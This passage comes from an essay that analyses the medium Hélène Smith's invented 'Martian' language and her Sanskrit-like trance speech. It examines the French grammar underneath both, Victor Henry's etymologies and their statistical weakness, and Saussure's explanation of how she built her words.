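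Flournoy also pointed out that *et* ("and") and *est* ("is") sound almost the same in French, and that their Martian equivalents, *ni* and *né*, differ by only one vowel. I give this little weight, because so many short Martian words end in *é* or *i* that pairs like this are bound to occur by chance. For the same reason, the case of *é* is only somewhat stronger. The useless *m*, the missing *ani* and the contractions are much more persuasive, because each depends on a particular rule of French.

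Martian nouns also have the same genders as their French equivalents. The words for "hand", "joy" and "earth" are feminine, and those for "boat", "bird" and "day" are masculine. Smith even copied an exception. *Âme* ("soul") is feminine, but French speakers say *mon âme*, with the masculine word for "my", because *âme* begins with a vowel. In November 1897 she used the masculine *êzi* ("my") with the Martian word for "soul", then gave the adjective "joyful" its feminine ending.

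She did not always follow the French so closely. In a text from October 1898, "his existence" uses *bé*, the Martian word for the feminine *sa*, where French requires the masculine *son* before a vowel. The same text uses two Martian words for *te envoie* ("sends you"), where French contracts them to *t'envoie*. These departures are small, and both phrases still have one Martian word for each French word, in the same order.

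### An alphabet without capitals

Smith first wrote Martian on 22 August 1897. The sitters guessed that the first three words were the names of the three Martians she saw holding up the words, which let them identify their first letters. The next day she sent Flournoy some labels she had written at work in what she called a rose-coloured fog. They included the French words *lumière* ("light") and *prairie* ("meadow") in Martian characters, so the alphabet could already be used to write French.

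Each of the 21 Martian letters corresponds to a letter of the French alphabet, although the characters look exotic and nobody could guess their values from their shapes. The missing five are *j* and *x*, whose sounds Flournoy had not found in Martian, and *q*, *w* and *y*, which would only have duplicated *k*, *v* and *i*. The writing runs from left to right, with no capitals, no accents and almost no punctuation. A dot above the first letter often marks a name, and another dot replaces the second of two identical letters.

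Flournoy thought that the shapes of some Martian letters showed the order in which Smith had invented them. The signs for *a* and *b* resemble each other, as do those for *g* and *h*, for *s* and *t*, and for the letters from *k* to *n*. If he was right, she went through the French alphabet in order and made some signs by varying the previous one. But he judged the resemblances by eye, and with 21 simple signs, some neighbours will look alike whatever the order.

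The spelling is better evidence of French influence. In French, the letter *c* is pronounced *s* before *e* or *i* and *k* before *a*, and is part of the *sh* sound in *ch*. The Martian *c* follows the same pattern, as in *cé* ("I"), *carimi* ("window") and *ché* ("your"). The Martian *s* is usually hard but becomes a *z* sound between vowels, also as in French, even though Martian has a separate letter for *z*. These patterns developed in French over centuries because pronunciation changed faster than spelling. A new alphabet has no such history, so its inventor could have given every sound its own letter.

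Smith did simplify in one respect, by leaving out the silent letters that fill French words. Even final consonants are sounded in Martian. The one exception is a small, unpronounced wavy sign at the end of plural nouns and some adjectives. *Mirâ* is "farewell", for example, and "three farewells" is *banâ mirâ* followed by the wavy sign. The sign resembles the French plural *s*, which is also usually silent and is the silent letter French schoolchildren are taught most insistently to write.

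### The vowels, and speaking in tongues

Flournoy found no sound in Martian that French lacks. Neighbouring languages on earth usually differ by a few sounds, such as the German *ch* or the English *th*, and he thought it strange that a language from another planet had none of its own. But the listeners spoke French and had no recording, so they might have written an unfamiliar sound as the nearest French one. Flournoy would have liked to use a phonograph, but people in trance would not keep still while somebody adjusted it. Smith's own writing partly makes up for the lack of a recording, since she never needed a letter for a sound outside French.

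The proportions of the sounds are another matter. Flournoy counted the vowels a listener would hear in the Martian texts and in their French translations:

| Vowels | Martian | French |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| closed *e*, as in *été* | 36.9% | 14.3% |
| open *e*, as in *aloès* | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| **All high vowels** | **73.3%** | **32.3%** |
| **Middle vowels** (*a*, *o*) | **18.6%** | **19.4%** |
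| mute *e* | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| *u* | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| nasal vowels and combinations such as *ou* and *oi* | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| **All low vowels** | **8.0%** | **48.4%** |

"High" here refers to a vowel's natural pitch. An *i* sounds brighter than an *ou*, even when both are sung on the same note. Flournoy compared each text with its own translation, so the difference can't come from the subject matter, and it is far too large to depend on a few doubtful accents. Martian did sound different from French, and Flournoy could tell within a few syllables whether Smith was speaking Martian or her "Hindoo".

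He attributed the bright vowels to Smith's mood. Some people associate high sounds with vivid colours, and her Mars was vividly coloured, so he concluded that a single emotional state had produced both the scenery and the language. This is possible, but the table does not show it. A simpler explanation is that she was trying not to sound French. Mute *e*, nasal vowels and vowel combinations make up about 45% of the French vowels but less than 6% of the Martian ones, and the nasals are among the first things a foreigner notices about French. She also gave most of her words the same few endings. In the sentence about Astané's house, eight of the twelve words end in *é* or *i*.

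The table does not help to show that Martian came from French either. Taken alone, it would count slightly against a French origin, since a real foreign language would also differ from French in its proportions of vowels. The case for French rests on Martian's set of sounds, its spelling and above all its grammar.

Later researchers, working from tape recordings, found the same combination of familiar sounds and unfamiliar proportions in religious speaking in tongues, or glossolalia. Bryant and O'Connell (1971), in *A phonemic analysis of nine samples of glossolalic speech*, compared recordings of glossolalia with ordinary English from the same speakers. Every sound in the glossolalia belonged to English, but the frequencies bore little relation to those in the speakers' English, and the vowels accounted for most of the difference. Smith's unusual vowels are therefore not evidence that her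 Martian came from an unusual source.

Atkins (2014), in *Phonetic Descriptions of Glossolalia*, transcribed three English speakers and found that each used only some of the sounds of English. Anderson (1972), in *Glossolalia*, studied one speaker, whose patterns came mainly from their native language. These patterns changed somewhat over time, but the underlying ones persisted. Darrault-Harris (2023), in *Une utopie langagière*, mentions cases with only six consonants and three vowels. He also describes a patient with schizophrenia in Quebec who spoke French and English and had five invented languages, most of them named. In the printed sample, the patient used a limited set of sounds from both French and English and left out the English *th*.

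The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society contrasts two views from 1972 of what produces such speech. The linguist William Samarin argued that glossolalia is a simplified form of the speaker's own language, which anyone with normal abilities can learn to produce in the right setting. The anthropologist Felicitas Goodman was struck by similarities between cultures, and her work became the main support for the view that an altered state of consciousness shapes the speech. Her recordings also show that a group influences how its members speak. *Phonetic Analysis of Glossolalia in Four Cultural Settings* (Goodman, 1969) found that the sounds varied somewhat between four English- and Spanish-speaking groups but followed a rigid pattern within each. Smith had no Martian-speaking congregation to imitate. Her sounds fit Samarin's account well, but they do not show whether she could have produced the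 language without a trance.

The comparison with speaking in tongues holds only for the sounds. Fasold reports in *Books in Review* that about 83% of the people who answered Samarin's questionnaire believed their tongues were real languages, but Samarin concluded that glossolalia is "fundamentally not language". Darrault-Harris notes that a speaker can neither translate nor repeat it, whereas Smith could do both with her short Martian texts. Glossolalia also has no grammar that a linguist could compare with English, while Smith's Martian had so much grammar that it revealed the language's French source.

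### Slips, and what Smith had to invent

Smith's vocabulary was very consistent. *Êzi* meant "my" in December 1896 and still did in June 1899. Flournoy did not show her the full translations or the alphabet until October 1898, so she was not simply studying his notes. He credited her with a considerable feat of memory, but a private word list would have produced the same consistency, and the texts cannot rule one out.

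She sometimes made mistakes. One sentence from May 1897 has *sé* for "and" instead of the usual *ni*, and *viche* for "our" instead of *iche*. Several sitters wrote down the same forms both when she first spoke the sentence and when Esenale translated it, so these were not transcription errors. "Small" was *kiné* in 1896 and *niké* a year later, with the consonants swapped. *Êvé* usually means "am", but in one early text it translates *tiens* ("keep"). She left the vowel out of *zé* in a written text, but Esenale later pronounced the word with the vowel. Two words from the Indian story, *Adèl* and *yestad*, appeared in a Martian sentence minutes before an Indian scene began.

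Some of the changes look more like revisions than mistakes. Until June 1897, *ké* meant both *que* and the negative *ne*. From September 1897, *ne* was *kié*, which removed the ambiguity. Flournoy treated an earlier *ké* as an error that the later written texts corrected, but Smith had used it consistently until then.

The Martian sentences, mistakes included, kept to French word order for three years. A spiritist could say the medium sometimes misheard the Martians, which would explain the mistakes but not the word order.

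In August 1898 Smith copied the words *Astané né zé ten ti vi*, "Astané is there near you". Flournoy asked whether *zé* was a mistake, since it normally meant *le* ("the"). Smith compared it with the letters she saw in the air and insisted it was correct. In French, *là* ("there") sounds exactly like *la*, the feminine "the", so she had apparently taken "there" for an article and then chosen the wrong gender. In the last text "there" is *zi*, the Martian for *la*.

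Flournoy concluded that Martian was French with the sounds changed. Smith, or some part of her mind, had turned French sentences into Martian ones by "replacing each word by some other chosen at random". The evidence for this word-for-word replacement seems to me overwhelming. She had to invent only a few hundred words, an alphabet and a characteristic sound, because the word order, genders, negatives and idioms came from French. Flournoy still called Martian a language. No community used it, but he thought the same objection could be made to Volapük and Esperanto, which were invented for international use.

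Flournoy's attempt to work out the inventor's age is less convincing. He called Martian "an infantile travesty of French" and thought only a child could suppose that languages differ in nothing but their words. He added that Martian had no German grammar, so the part of Hélène Smith's mind that made it must date from before her German lessons. But plenty of adults who have never thought about grammar would invent a language in the same way, and someone composing sentences in a trance has little reason to struggle with German word order.

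The linguist Victor Henry published a book on Smith's Martian in 1901. According to Brunet, he also considered the grammar a plain copy of French that Flournoy had already analysed thoroughly, and he spent most of the book on the vocabulary. He did not believe that Smith had chosen the words at random.

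## Where the Martian words came from

Flournoy noticed that *haudan* ("house") has its consonants and vowels in the same places as *maison*, but he found no general rule for turning French words into Martian ones. He thought that the part of Smith's mind that invented the Martian words knew only French. Henry disagreed on both points. In *Le langage martien* (1901) he proposed a source for nearly every word, and more than a third of these sources involved German or Hungarian.

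Henry, professor of Sanskrit and comparative grammar at the University of Paris, heard of the case from Auguste Barth, the scholar who had looked up De Marlès. Henry worked from the forty printed texts and sent his first attempts to Flournoy, who encouraged him and answered his questions about Smith.

### Henry's premise and his rules

Henry believed that people invent nothing and only remember. He asked his readers to imagine someone who calls a table *mèche* for no reason. Such a person would struggle to remember the word, because nothing would connect it with tables. He would also have to resist the associations that came to mind each time he needed a new word. People who use slang to hide their meaning disguise ordinary words instead, which is easier. Henry concluded that Smith had done the same without knowing it.

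Smith kept the meanings of hundreds of Martian words consistent for three years. Links to familiar words would certainly have helped her, but people also learn arbitrary words by repetition, so her consistency doesn't show that every Martian word had such a link.

Henry also had a theory to defend. He had argued in an 1896 book that speakers are unconscious of the processes by which they make language. Henry's colleague Michel Bréal, however, believed that human will plays a part in how words change meaning, as Brunet explains. If a woman in a trance changed meanings in the same ways as ordinary speakers, Henry would have something like experimental evidence for his theory.

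His rules for how a word could be disguised were loose. Vowels could change almost freely. A consonant could be replaced by a similar one, such as *t* by *d* or *r* by *l*, or even by the letter next to it in the alphabet, which is how he derived *lé* from *me*. Sounds could change places, as in *chiré* ("son") from *chéri* ("darling"). Smith certainly did this at least once, when *kiné* ("small") became *niké*. A word could also lose its beginning, middle or end and gain a stock Martian ending, so that *merveilleux* ("marvellous") became *mervé* ("superb").

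Meanings could shift too. Henry traced *épizi*, the colour rose, to *épine* ("thorn") through the saying "no roses without thorns". He traced *abadâ* ("a little") to *abondant* ("abundant"), reasoning that opposites suggest each other. Two words could also merge. He had once heard a nervous young woman on a horse ask for the *rides*, a mixture of *rênes*, *guides* and *bride* (reins and bridle), and the people around her handed them over without noticing anything odd. A word could also pass through another language, often through a pun.

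Most of these things happen in ordinary speech or slang. The difficulty is that Henry could combine as many of them as he needed.

### Three puns

The Martian word *nazère* translates *trompe* in the French for "I am not mistaken". *Tromper* means "to deceive", but a *trompe* is also an elephant's trunk, which is a nose, and the German for "nose" is *Nase*. The rest of *nazère* comes from the ending of *tromper*. This derivation requires one pun and one translation, and *Nase* is a word most beginners in German learn.

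Deriving *tiziné* ("tomorrow") takes more steps. The French *demain* sounds much like *deux mains* ("two hands"), and two hands have ten fingers. The Hungarian for "ten" is *tíz*, which fits the sound of *tiziné* perfectly when combined with the common Martian ending *-iné*. A child might well learn to count to ten from a Hungarian father, but nothing in the texts indicates that Smith was thinking of hands or fingers.

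Henry's derivation of *éréduté* ("solitary") is the weakest of the three. He split *solitaire* into *sol*, *i* and *taire*. *Taire* sounds like *terre* ("earth"), which is *Erde* in German, and from this he got *éréd*. *Sol* is the French name for the note G, so he replaced it with *ut*, an old name for C. He changed the *i* to *é*. He wrote this as an equation and called the formula mathematical, yet he had no reason to translate one half of the word and change the note in the other, or to choose *ut* over *ré*, *mi*, *fa*, *la* or *si*.

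Flournoy liked these derivations. In June 1900 he wrote to Henry that those of *tiziné* and *éréduté* seemed completely satisfactory, because dreams worked in just this way. An appeal to dreams can justify almost any derivation, though dreams do contain puns. Henry derived *amiché* ("hands") from the Ameshaspands, divine beings of Persian religion, whom he thought Smith had come across in a novel about the East. In his account, the French *main* led to the German or English *hand*, *hand* recalled the end of *Ameshaspand*, and the beginning of that name became the Martian word. He considered this hardly doubtful, though he said he would never have dared to print it if dreams had to be plausible.

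### A source for 243 words out of 248

Henry's final count was as follows:

| Proposed source | Words |
|---|---|
| French alone | 110 |
| Hungarian alone | 55 |
| German alone | 25 |
| English alone | 3 |
| "Oriental" languages, mainly Sanskrit | 5 |
| Mixtures of these | 29 |
| Other Martian words | 16 |
| Unexplained | 5 |
| **Total** | **248** |

The five unexplained words were *estotiné* ("my last"), *ianiné* ("envelops"), *lâmée* ("until"), *poré* ("to stay") and *ruzzi* ("middle"). Henry's count excluded names and what he called the small words, such as articles, pronouns and short prepositions. Leaving out the small words makes his result look better, because he often gave up on them. He found no convincing source for *ché* ("your", 13 occurrences) or *mis* ("a", nine occurrences). Smith used these words far more often than most words in the table.

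He concluded that almost every Martian word certainly came from a real language, and that better methods would probably account for the rest. He believed that every word Smith produced was already somewhere in her memory, and that nobody could invent a language.

The table does not justify so much confidence. Henry himself marked about twenty of the French derivations and many of the Hungarian ones as doubtful. After setting aside the doubtful cases, he attributed a good third of the vocabulary to French alone. He also counted his failures as future successes, so no result could have been evidence against his theory.

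### Too many ways to find a match

Henry's rules could easily produce a match by chance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a French word suggests five related ideas, and that French, German and Hungarian each have two words for each idea, making thirty possible sources. The vowels hardly matter, and Henry's exchanges reduce the consonants to about six groups. Suppose also that a Martian word, without its ending, has two consonants from different groups. A possible source with two consonants would match it, in either order, about one time in 18. With thirty sources, the chance of at least one match is about 80%.

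The real figure could be higher or lower, since some consonants are much more common than others. But the calculation leaves out puns, mergers, opposites and missing syllables, all of which make a match easier. A scholar as learned and patient as Henry could probably have found derivations for most words in a list of nonsense.

His own corrections show how easily he found alternatives. He first traced *méné*, a female friend, to the Hungarian *menni* ("to go") by a complicated route, then replaced this with the German *meine* ("mine"). He took *tazié* ("throws") from a Hungarian verb for using a sling, then decided that the French *extasiée* ("in ecstasy") was better. He derived *mis* from *tivé* ("of a") through two German words, but withdrew this when he noticed that Smith had said *mis* a few seconds before *tivé*. But he kept his derivation of *atimi* ("happiness") from *adzi* ("well"),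 although *atimi* appears earlier in the texts, arguing that a word could exist in Smith's subconscious before anyone heard it.

He also found good matches in languages that he had no reason to think Smith knew. *Toué* ("in") resembles a Breton word for "among". Henry rejected Breton because there was no evidence that she had encountered it, and chose a Hungarian word for "trunk" or "root" instead, though its meaning fits less well. *Nipuné* ("fear") is almost identical to the Sanskrit *nipuna*, which means "skilful", and he rightly ignored the resemblance. Breton and Sanskrit words can resemble Martian ones by accident, so Hungarian words can too.

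A list of random syllables would make a fair control, but Henry did not use one. A researcher could draw random syllables, using each letter as often as Smith did, add her favourite endings, and assign the results to the same 248 French meanings. A linguist who had never seen the Martian texts would then look for sources in both lists, without knowing which was Smith's, using Henry's languages and rules and spending the same time on each. Henry's 243 derivations would mean very little if the random list yielded 230, but if it yielded only 100, he would have found something. A second control, which Henry also did not run, could replace Hungarian with a language that Smith had certainly never heard. If Finnish, for example, also accounted for about 55 words, the Hungarian total would be worthless as evidence.

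He faced one blind test by accident. The nineteenth text ends with *milé piri mirâ*, and at first he knew only that *mirâ* meant "farewell". He derived *milé* from *mille* ("thousand") and *piri* from *reprises* ("times"), which gave "a thousand times farewell". The guess was sensible, because Smith's Martians often repeated their farewells. Then he learned of Smith's own translation, "quickly again". He admitted that this had almost stopped him from publishing.

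Henry decided that Esenale, the spirit who translated, had made up a new meaning to hide the French. Flournoy agreed and pressed Esenale to translate the text again in June 1900. After long silences, Smith murmured the French for "friend, I cannot", then "quickly again farewell". Flournoy suspected that she was remembering the answer she had given the previous September. Henry and Flournoy may have been right, since *milé* looks very much like *mille*. Even so, this was the only derivation that Henry made before seeing Smith's translation and could later check, and it failed.

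The same sitting raises another problem for Henry, who assumed that Smith remembered her words because each was linked to something she already knew. She could no longer translate *triné* ("to speak") or *sandiné* ("for a long time"), though she had used both more than once. If he was right, the links did not help her here, but she was impatient and may not have tried very hard.

### Did she use German and Hungarian?

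The most believable foreign sources are those that need no pun and little or no change of meaning:

| Martian | Meaning | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| modé | mother | German *Mutter* or English *mother* |
| gudé | good | German *gut* or English *good* |
| cêné | beautiful | German *schöne* |
| imâ | sky | German *Himmel* |
| bindié | finds | German *finden* |
| lâmi | here is | Hungarian *lám* ("see!") |
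| kiné | small | Hungarian *kicsiny* |

Some of the matches on this list could also be chance. On the same rough assumptions as before, about seven of the 248 words would share two consonants, in the same order, with their ordinary German translations by luck. But *gudé* is closer to *gut* than that, because the vowel fits as well. "Mother", "good", "beautiful" and "sky" are also words that a reluctant pupil might remember from her first lessons. A few Martian words probably came from German.

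Henry answered Flournoy's point about the missing German grammar by arguing that someone with no taste for languages could forget the grammar and keep some of the words. He also doubted that a childish part of Smith's mind would be sealed off from everything she had learned later. His answer is good, but he could have strengthened it with Smith's age during her German lessons, which Flournoy's book gave as twelve to fifteen. Henry overlooked this until he wrote his closing notes. Even if the inventor of Martian had the mind of a twelve-year-old, as he supposed, she might already have begun German.

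The case for Hungarian is weaker. Smith believed she knew no Hungarian. Henry, who came from Alsace, answered that his own daughters had never been there, but he often said a word or two to them in the dialect of Colmar. If asked for one of those words, they would honestly have said they did not know it. Brunet says Flournoy also thought that Smith's father must have said a few Hungarian words to her at some time. *Lám* and *kicsiny* are the sort of words a father might use with a small child.

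Many of the 55 Martian words that Henry traced to Hungarian have unconvincing derivations. He derived *ivré* ("sacred") from the Hungarian for a folio volume, because sacred books tend to be large, and then wondered where Smith could have learned such a term. *Tarviné* ("language") has the same consonants as *törvény* ("law"), but to connect their meanings he had to go from law to a lawyer's speech, and then to language in general.

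Hungarian was mentioned at the séances before Martian existed. Cifali's *The Making of Martian* prints the record of a sitting on 26 May 1895, at which the table spelled out *koos oluu opoq unly*. After the first word someone asked whether it was Hungarian, and the table answered yes. The words do not look Hungarian, and the table said yes to most other questions that evening. The record shows how easily the sitters could get agreement, but it is not evidence that Smith knew Hungarian, her father's language.

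### Words with a visible origin

A few words can be explained without a chain of puns because the sitters recorded how they came about. In February 1896, Smith refused to translate her first long Martian speech. Lemaître then asked her who had been at a recent sitting, though he already knew. Cifali relates that she named those present, putting *métich*, *médache* or *métaganich* before the names. When he asked how many there were, she said *kintch*. These words stand for *monsieur*, *madame*, *mademoiselle* and *quatre* ("four"). The first three keep the opening *m* of the French, and *kintch* keeps the opening *k* sound. Henry's theory works well for these words because he needed so little of it. He compared their endings to *-uche*, *-anche* and *-oche*, which French slang adds to ordinary words.

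Other words seem to have come from the Martian words around them. Henry noticed that *misaïmé* ("flowers") and *finaïmé* ("scents") occur in the same short speech, and thought that the ending of one had suggested the ending of the other. No word in the texts began with *u* until 28 November 1897, when Smith used *uméz* ("make"), *udâni* ("dreams") and *uri* ("evening") almost together. Some words also form families, such as *kêmâ* ("male") and *kêmisi* ("female"). *Kévi* ("when"), *kiché* ("why") and *kiz* ("which") all begin with the same sound.

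These patterns are better evidence than most of the etymologies because readers can find them in the texts without consulting dictionaries. Flournoy's theory of random choice does not explain why related words resemble each other. Henry's theory that Smith drew on her memory of real languages is incomplete, because she also made new Martian words from old ones and sometimes repeated a sound she had just used.

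### How linguists received the etymologies

Henry's colleagues were not persuaded. According to the historian of linguistics Christian Puech, whom Brunet quotes, they took the derivations for the fantasy of a retired scholar, though Henry was about fifty and still held his chair. Later writers have taken more interest in him. In a 2004 volume on Henry's work that Puech edited, *Linguistique et partages disciplinaires à la charnière des XIXe et XXe siècles*, Jean-Jacques Courtine argued, as Brunet reports, that such word games would be perfectly acceptable within Freud's theory of the unconscious.

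That comparison explains why the derivations appealed to Flournoy, but it does not make them more reliable. A psychoanalyst can at least ask a patient what *demain* brings to mind, but Henry supplied the associations himself, and as a professor of comparative grammar, he knew many more words than Smith did.

Henry's claim that Martian came from memory is true in a weak sense. Smith used syllables that a French speaker could pronounce, and some of her words are plainly altered French or, probably, German. His stronger claim, that each word goes back to a particular older word, holds for perhaps a few dozen cases. For most of the rest, we cannot tell from the evidence whether Smith had forgotten a source or made up the sound on the spot. Flournoy found no rule behind her choice of words, but that does not show she chose them at random. Henry could also have found sources for words that she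 did not take from memory.

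## The Sanskrit-like speech and Saussure's explanation

Henry had forty Martian texts with translations, but nobody had anything comparable for the language of the Indian story. Smith spoke it in some thirty scenes over four years, often so quickly and indistinctly that the sitters caught only scraps. Leopold occasionally offered a loose paraphrase, but never a word-for-word translation. Flournoy knew no Sanskrit, the ancient learned language of India, so he sent the best fragments to scholars who did. One was his Geneva colleague Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913), whose later lectures helped to found modern linguistics. Saussure became involved in May 1896 and also attended séances. At one of them, Smith's story included a past life for him as a character called Miousa.

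### Real words in bad company

The first two words came on 6 March 1895, when Smith solemnly blessed Flournoy with *atiêyâ ganapatinâmâ*. The scholars could not interpret *atiêyâ* with certainty, but the second word was easy. Ganapati is another name for Ganesha, the elephant-headed god of wisdom, and *nâmâ* means "name". Oltramare, one of the scholars, translated the compound as "who bears the name of Ganapati" without knowing where the words came from. Flournoy thought Ganesha, as the patron of scholars, was a fitting god for a princess to invoke when blessing a professor.

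Six months later Smith spoke tenderly to her imaginary prince, beginning *mama priya, mama radisivou, mama sadiou sivrouka, apa tava va signa damasa*. Leopold said that he knew no Sanskrit but could read her feelings, and he gave the sense as "My good, my excellent, my dearly loved Sivrouka, without thee where to find happiness?" Saussure found several real words in the speech, and others turned up in later scenes:

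| Smith's word or phrase | Nearest Sanskrit | Meaning | Saussure's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mama priya* | *mama priya* | my beloved | Good by itself, doubtful before a name |
| *mama sadiou* | *sâdho* | my good one | Needs a small correction |
| *apa tava* | *tava* | of you | A "barbarism" if it means "far from you" |
| *bagda* | *bhâga* | happiness | Only the first syllable fits |
| *attamana* | *âtmânam* | soul | A philosopher's word, wrong in a love scene |
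| *smayamâna* | *smayamâna* | smiling | Perhaps her best piece of Sanskrit |

Saussure admired *smayamâna* for three reasons, according to the French original, *Des Indes à la planète Mars* (Flournoy, 1900). The word has four syllables, it begins with two consonants, which Smith usually avoided, and it is a participle, whereas her Sanskrit normally had no grammar. The word is not proof that she could form participles, since she could have picked it up whole.

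Some of the other identifications required very generous interpretation. In February 1896 Smith took Flournoy's hand, studied its lines with apparent concern for his health, and said *tvandastroum*. Glardon, who spoke Hindustani, thought of *tandarast*, a word of Persian origin for "healthy". Flournoy doubted that anyone would have made the connection if she had not been reading a palm. Saussure stretched another speech into "from today, of you, Sivrouka, that I am … wife … not another day", but remarked that this had scarcely any connection with the scene.

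The choice of Sanskrit was itself a mistake. In Indian drama, kings and priests speak Sanskrit, but women answer them in Prakrit, the everyday speech that grew out of Sanskrit as French grew out of Latin. Smith's princess, Simandini, spoke no Prakrit. Saussure doubted that real courts had followed this stage convention, and he joked that Simandini, an Arab by birth, might not have had time to learn her husband's language properly before she died on his funeral pyre. That would explain her bad grammar, but it makes the choice of Sanskrit odder, because a foreign bride would learn the spoken language first. In fifteenth-century Kanara that was probably Kannada, which is not related to Sanskrit. A European who wanted something ancient and Indian would naturally think of Sanskrit.

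### How a blessing might become *atiêyâ ganapatinâmâ*

On 19 June 1896, Saussure sent Flournoy a letter with a postscript on how Smith might have made her first two words. He supposed that she wanted to say *je vous bénis au nom de Ganapati* ("I bless you in the name of Ganapati"). The French sentence stayed in her mind as a framework, but nothing she said could look French to her. She therefore had to put something exotic in the place of each word. She could make it up, or she could take it from any foreign language she half remembered, preferably one that suited the scene. Saussure then went through the sentence:

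1. *Je* ("I") becomes *a*. Smith remembers no exotic word for "I" and takes a sound at random, though the English *I* may have suggested it.
2. *Vous bénis* ("bless you") becomes *tiêyâ*. French puts "you" before the verb, but if English supplied the first word, English word order may follow. *Tiê* is then an invention meaning "bless", and *yâ* is the English *you* with its vowel changed to the commonest one in Sanskrit.
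3. *Au nom de Ganapati* ("in the name of Ganapati") becomes *ganapatinâmâ*. She must have found the god's name somewhere. *Nâmâ* is either the German *Name* or a Sanskrit word she had once seen. German also explains why the god comes first, as in *in Gottes Namen* ("in God's name").

Saussure called the result gibberish that took its materials wherever it could and invented them half the time. He presented the example as an illustration and attached no importance to the details. They are weak, since neither Smith nor Leopold ever said what the blessing meant, and the French sentence at the start was Saussure's own guess. There is also some doubt about the second step. Cooper's translation of the letter, in a paper on Saussure's part in the case, gives the last syllable as *yo*, which does not match what Smith said. Flournoy's book prints *yâ* and explains the change of vowel in square brackets.

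Flournoy accepted the German but not the English, which Smith had given up after two lessons. He suggested that the word came from a sneeze instead. French children imitate a sneeze with *atiou!*, and people respond to one with a blessing, so a dreaming mind might turn "bless you" into *atiêyâ*. Henry suggested the Sanskrit *adhyâya* ("chapter"), a heading that often appears in Indian books near an invocation of Ganesha. This would make sense if Smith had leafed through such a book. The three scholars each proposed a different origin, and nothing in the records shows which is correct.

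The general idea in the letter was much better than the example. When Saussure wrote the letter, Smith had been speaking Martian for only four months. The sitters knew the meanings of only a few words, and Esenale would not translate a whole sentence until November. Yet in trying to explain the Sanskrit-like speech, Saussure described the same word-for-word replacement that was later found in the translated Martian texts.

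Cooper also sees the letter as an early form of Saussure's later theory of language. In that theory, a speaker chooses each word from a set of associated words, and each choice affects what can come next. Steps one and two do resemble this, since a word borrowed from English brings English word order with it.

### Improvisation around a few words

Flournoy thought that Smith's Indian speech combined a few real words, which she used intelligently, with whatever sounds came to her. Esenale had translated Martian word by word, but Leopold only ever gave the general sense of the "Hindoo", which added little to what Smith's gestures already showed. Flournoy concluded that no exact translation existed, and he did not think the speech was based on French sentences. He compared it to her rapid Martian chatter, which nobody ever translated, rather than to the Martian texts.

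The speech of September 1895 supports him. Leopold's French begins with "my good" and "my excellent" and ends the list with "my dearly loved". In Smith's version "my beloved" comes first and "my good one" comes later, so hers cannot be a word-for-word translation of the French. Her "Hindoo" song also supports him. She sang it about half a dozen times, repeating *gaya* ("sing") over and over, but the other words varied widely in the listeners' notes. Mishearing could explain some of the variation, since even Saussure, who sat right beside her in June 1897, missed several words.

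Flournoy also thought she treated the two languages so differently because of the risk of being caught. She could invent Martian freely because nobody could contradict her, but Sanskrit has dictionaries, and a literal translation would have exposed any false word. This explanation assumes that the hidden part of her mind was quite cautious. She may simply have had less need to invent a vocabulary for Sanskrit because she already had a few real words.

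Smith knew what some of the words meant. After the song in June 1897, Leopold gave a translation that mentioned singing, love and springtime, and the song contained *gaya*, *priti* ("love") and *vasanta* ("spring"). The sitters had long been discussing her Sanskrit by then and could have revealed some meanings to her, but Leopold had already given the translations "dearly loved" and "good" in 1895, before Saussure was involved. If Smith learned the words from a book, it probably gave their meanings too.

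Saussure's final verdict was that the speech as a whole was a jumble of syllables rather than Sanskrit, though it contained some undeniably meaningful fragments of up to eight or ten syllables. The remaining syllables were unintelligible but never clashed with the general look of Sanskrit. This resemblance was less impressive than it seemed, because Smith kept to simple syllables and was very fond of the vowel *a*, which in Sanskrit outnumbers all the other vowels together by almost four to one. Anyone who strings together three or four syllables in *a* can therefore hardly avoid something that vaguely resembles a Sanskrit word.

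The records support him. In the whole speech of September 1895, two-thirds of the vowels (26 of 39) are *a*. The figure for Martian was about one in six, so Smith had not simply carried over a habit from one invented language to the other. The abundance of *a* also makes the shorter matches weaker evidence. A match for *bag* or *kana* could easily be accidental, whereas *ganapatinâmâ* and *smayamâna* are too long for that.

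Barth thought that Smith would have needed very little to start with, and he gave his grandmother as an example. She was a child in Alsace during the wars of the French Revolution, when troops were constantly passing through. Ashamed that she knew no French, she made up a speech of about ten lines that sounded French to her. It opened with real words, *je peux pas dire en français* ("I can't say in French"), and continued with random syllables and an occasional *vinaigre* ("vinegar") or *manger* ("eat"). She could still recite it when she was very old. She had imitated the sound of French with hardly any vocabulary or grammar, and without a trance. Smith's speech needs no greater talent, although Barth's grandmother heard French all around her and Smith had no such opportunity with Sanskrit.

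### Signs that she had read it

Flournoy was persuaded that Smith had learned some of her words by reading them, because she pronounced them with a French *u*. A French reader gives a printed *u* the sound in *battu* ("beaten"), whereas the Sanskrit vowel sounds like the French *ou*. Saussure wrote that a French *u* in *bahu* ("much"), a word from one of her speeches, would be among the most flagrant proofs that she was mechanically repeating something written. Flournoy had no doubt that she pronounced it that way, and she made the same mistake in *sumanas* and *uta*.

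The mistake also appeared in her handwriting. In an ordinary French letter, she once replaced the first syllable of *rubis* ("ruby") with the Sanskrit character for *ru*, which is actually pronounced *rou*. Another time, she put a Sanskrit *u* into *discutaient* ("were discussing"). Someone who had learned the characters from a speaker of Sanskrit would not have matched them with the French vowel.

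However, she did not always make this mistake. The sitters heard *mama souka* for *mama sukha* ("my delight"), with the correct vowel. French writers have often spelled Indian words with *ou*, so she could have read this one too, but probably not in the same source as *bahu*. She may have used two books, or heard some words and read others. There is good evidence that she read at least part of her Sanskrit, but weaker evidence for Flournoy's view that she heard none of it.

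### The missing *f*

In 1899 Saussure noticed that he could find no *f* in Smith's version of Sanskrit, which his theory did not explain. Real Sanskrit has no *f* either, but to someone who did not know this, the letter would seem as legitimate as any other consonant. Saussure put the odds at a hundred to one that a person freely inventing Sanskrit would use it.

Henry thought it far-fetched that Smith had noticed the absence of a letter from the few words she had seen. He pointed out that *f* was also rare in Martian. In both languages, he argued, her overriding aim was to avoid speaking French, and she avoided *f* because it was the first letter of *français* and therefore the French letter above all others.

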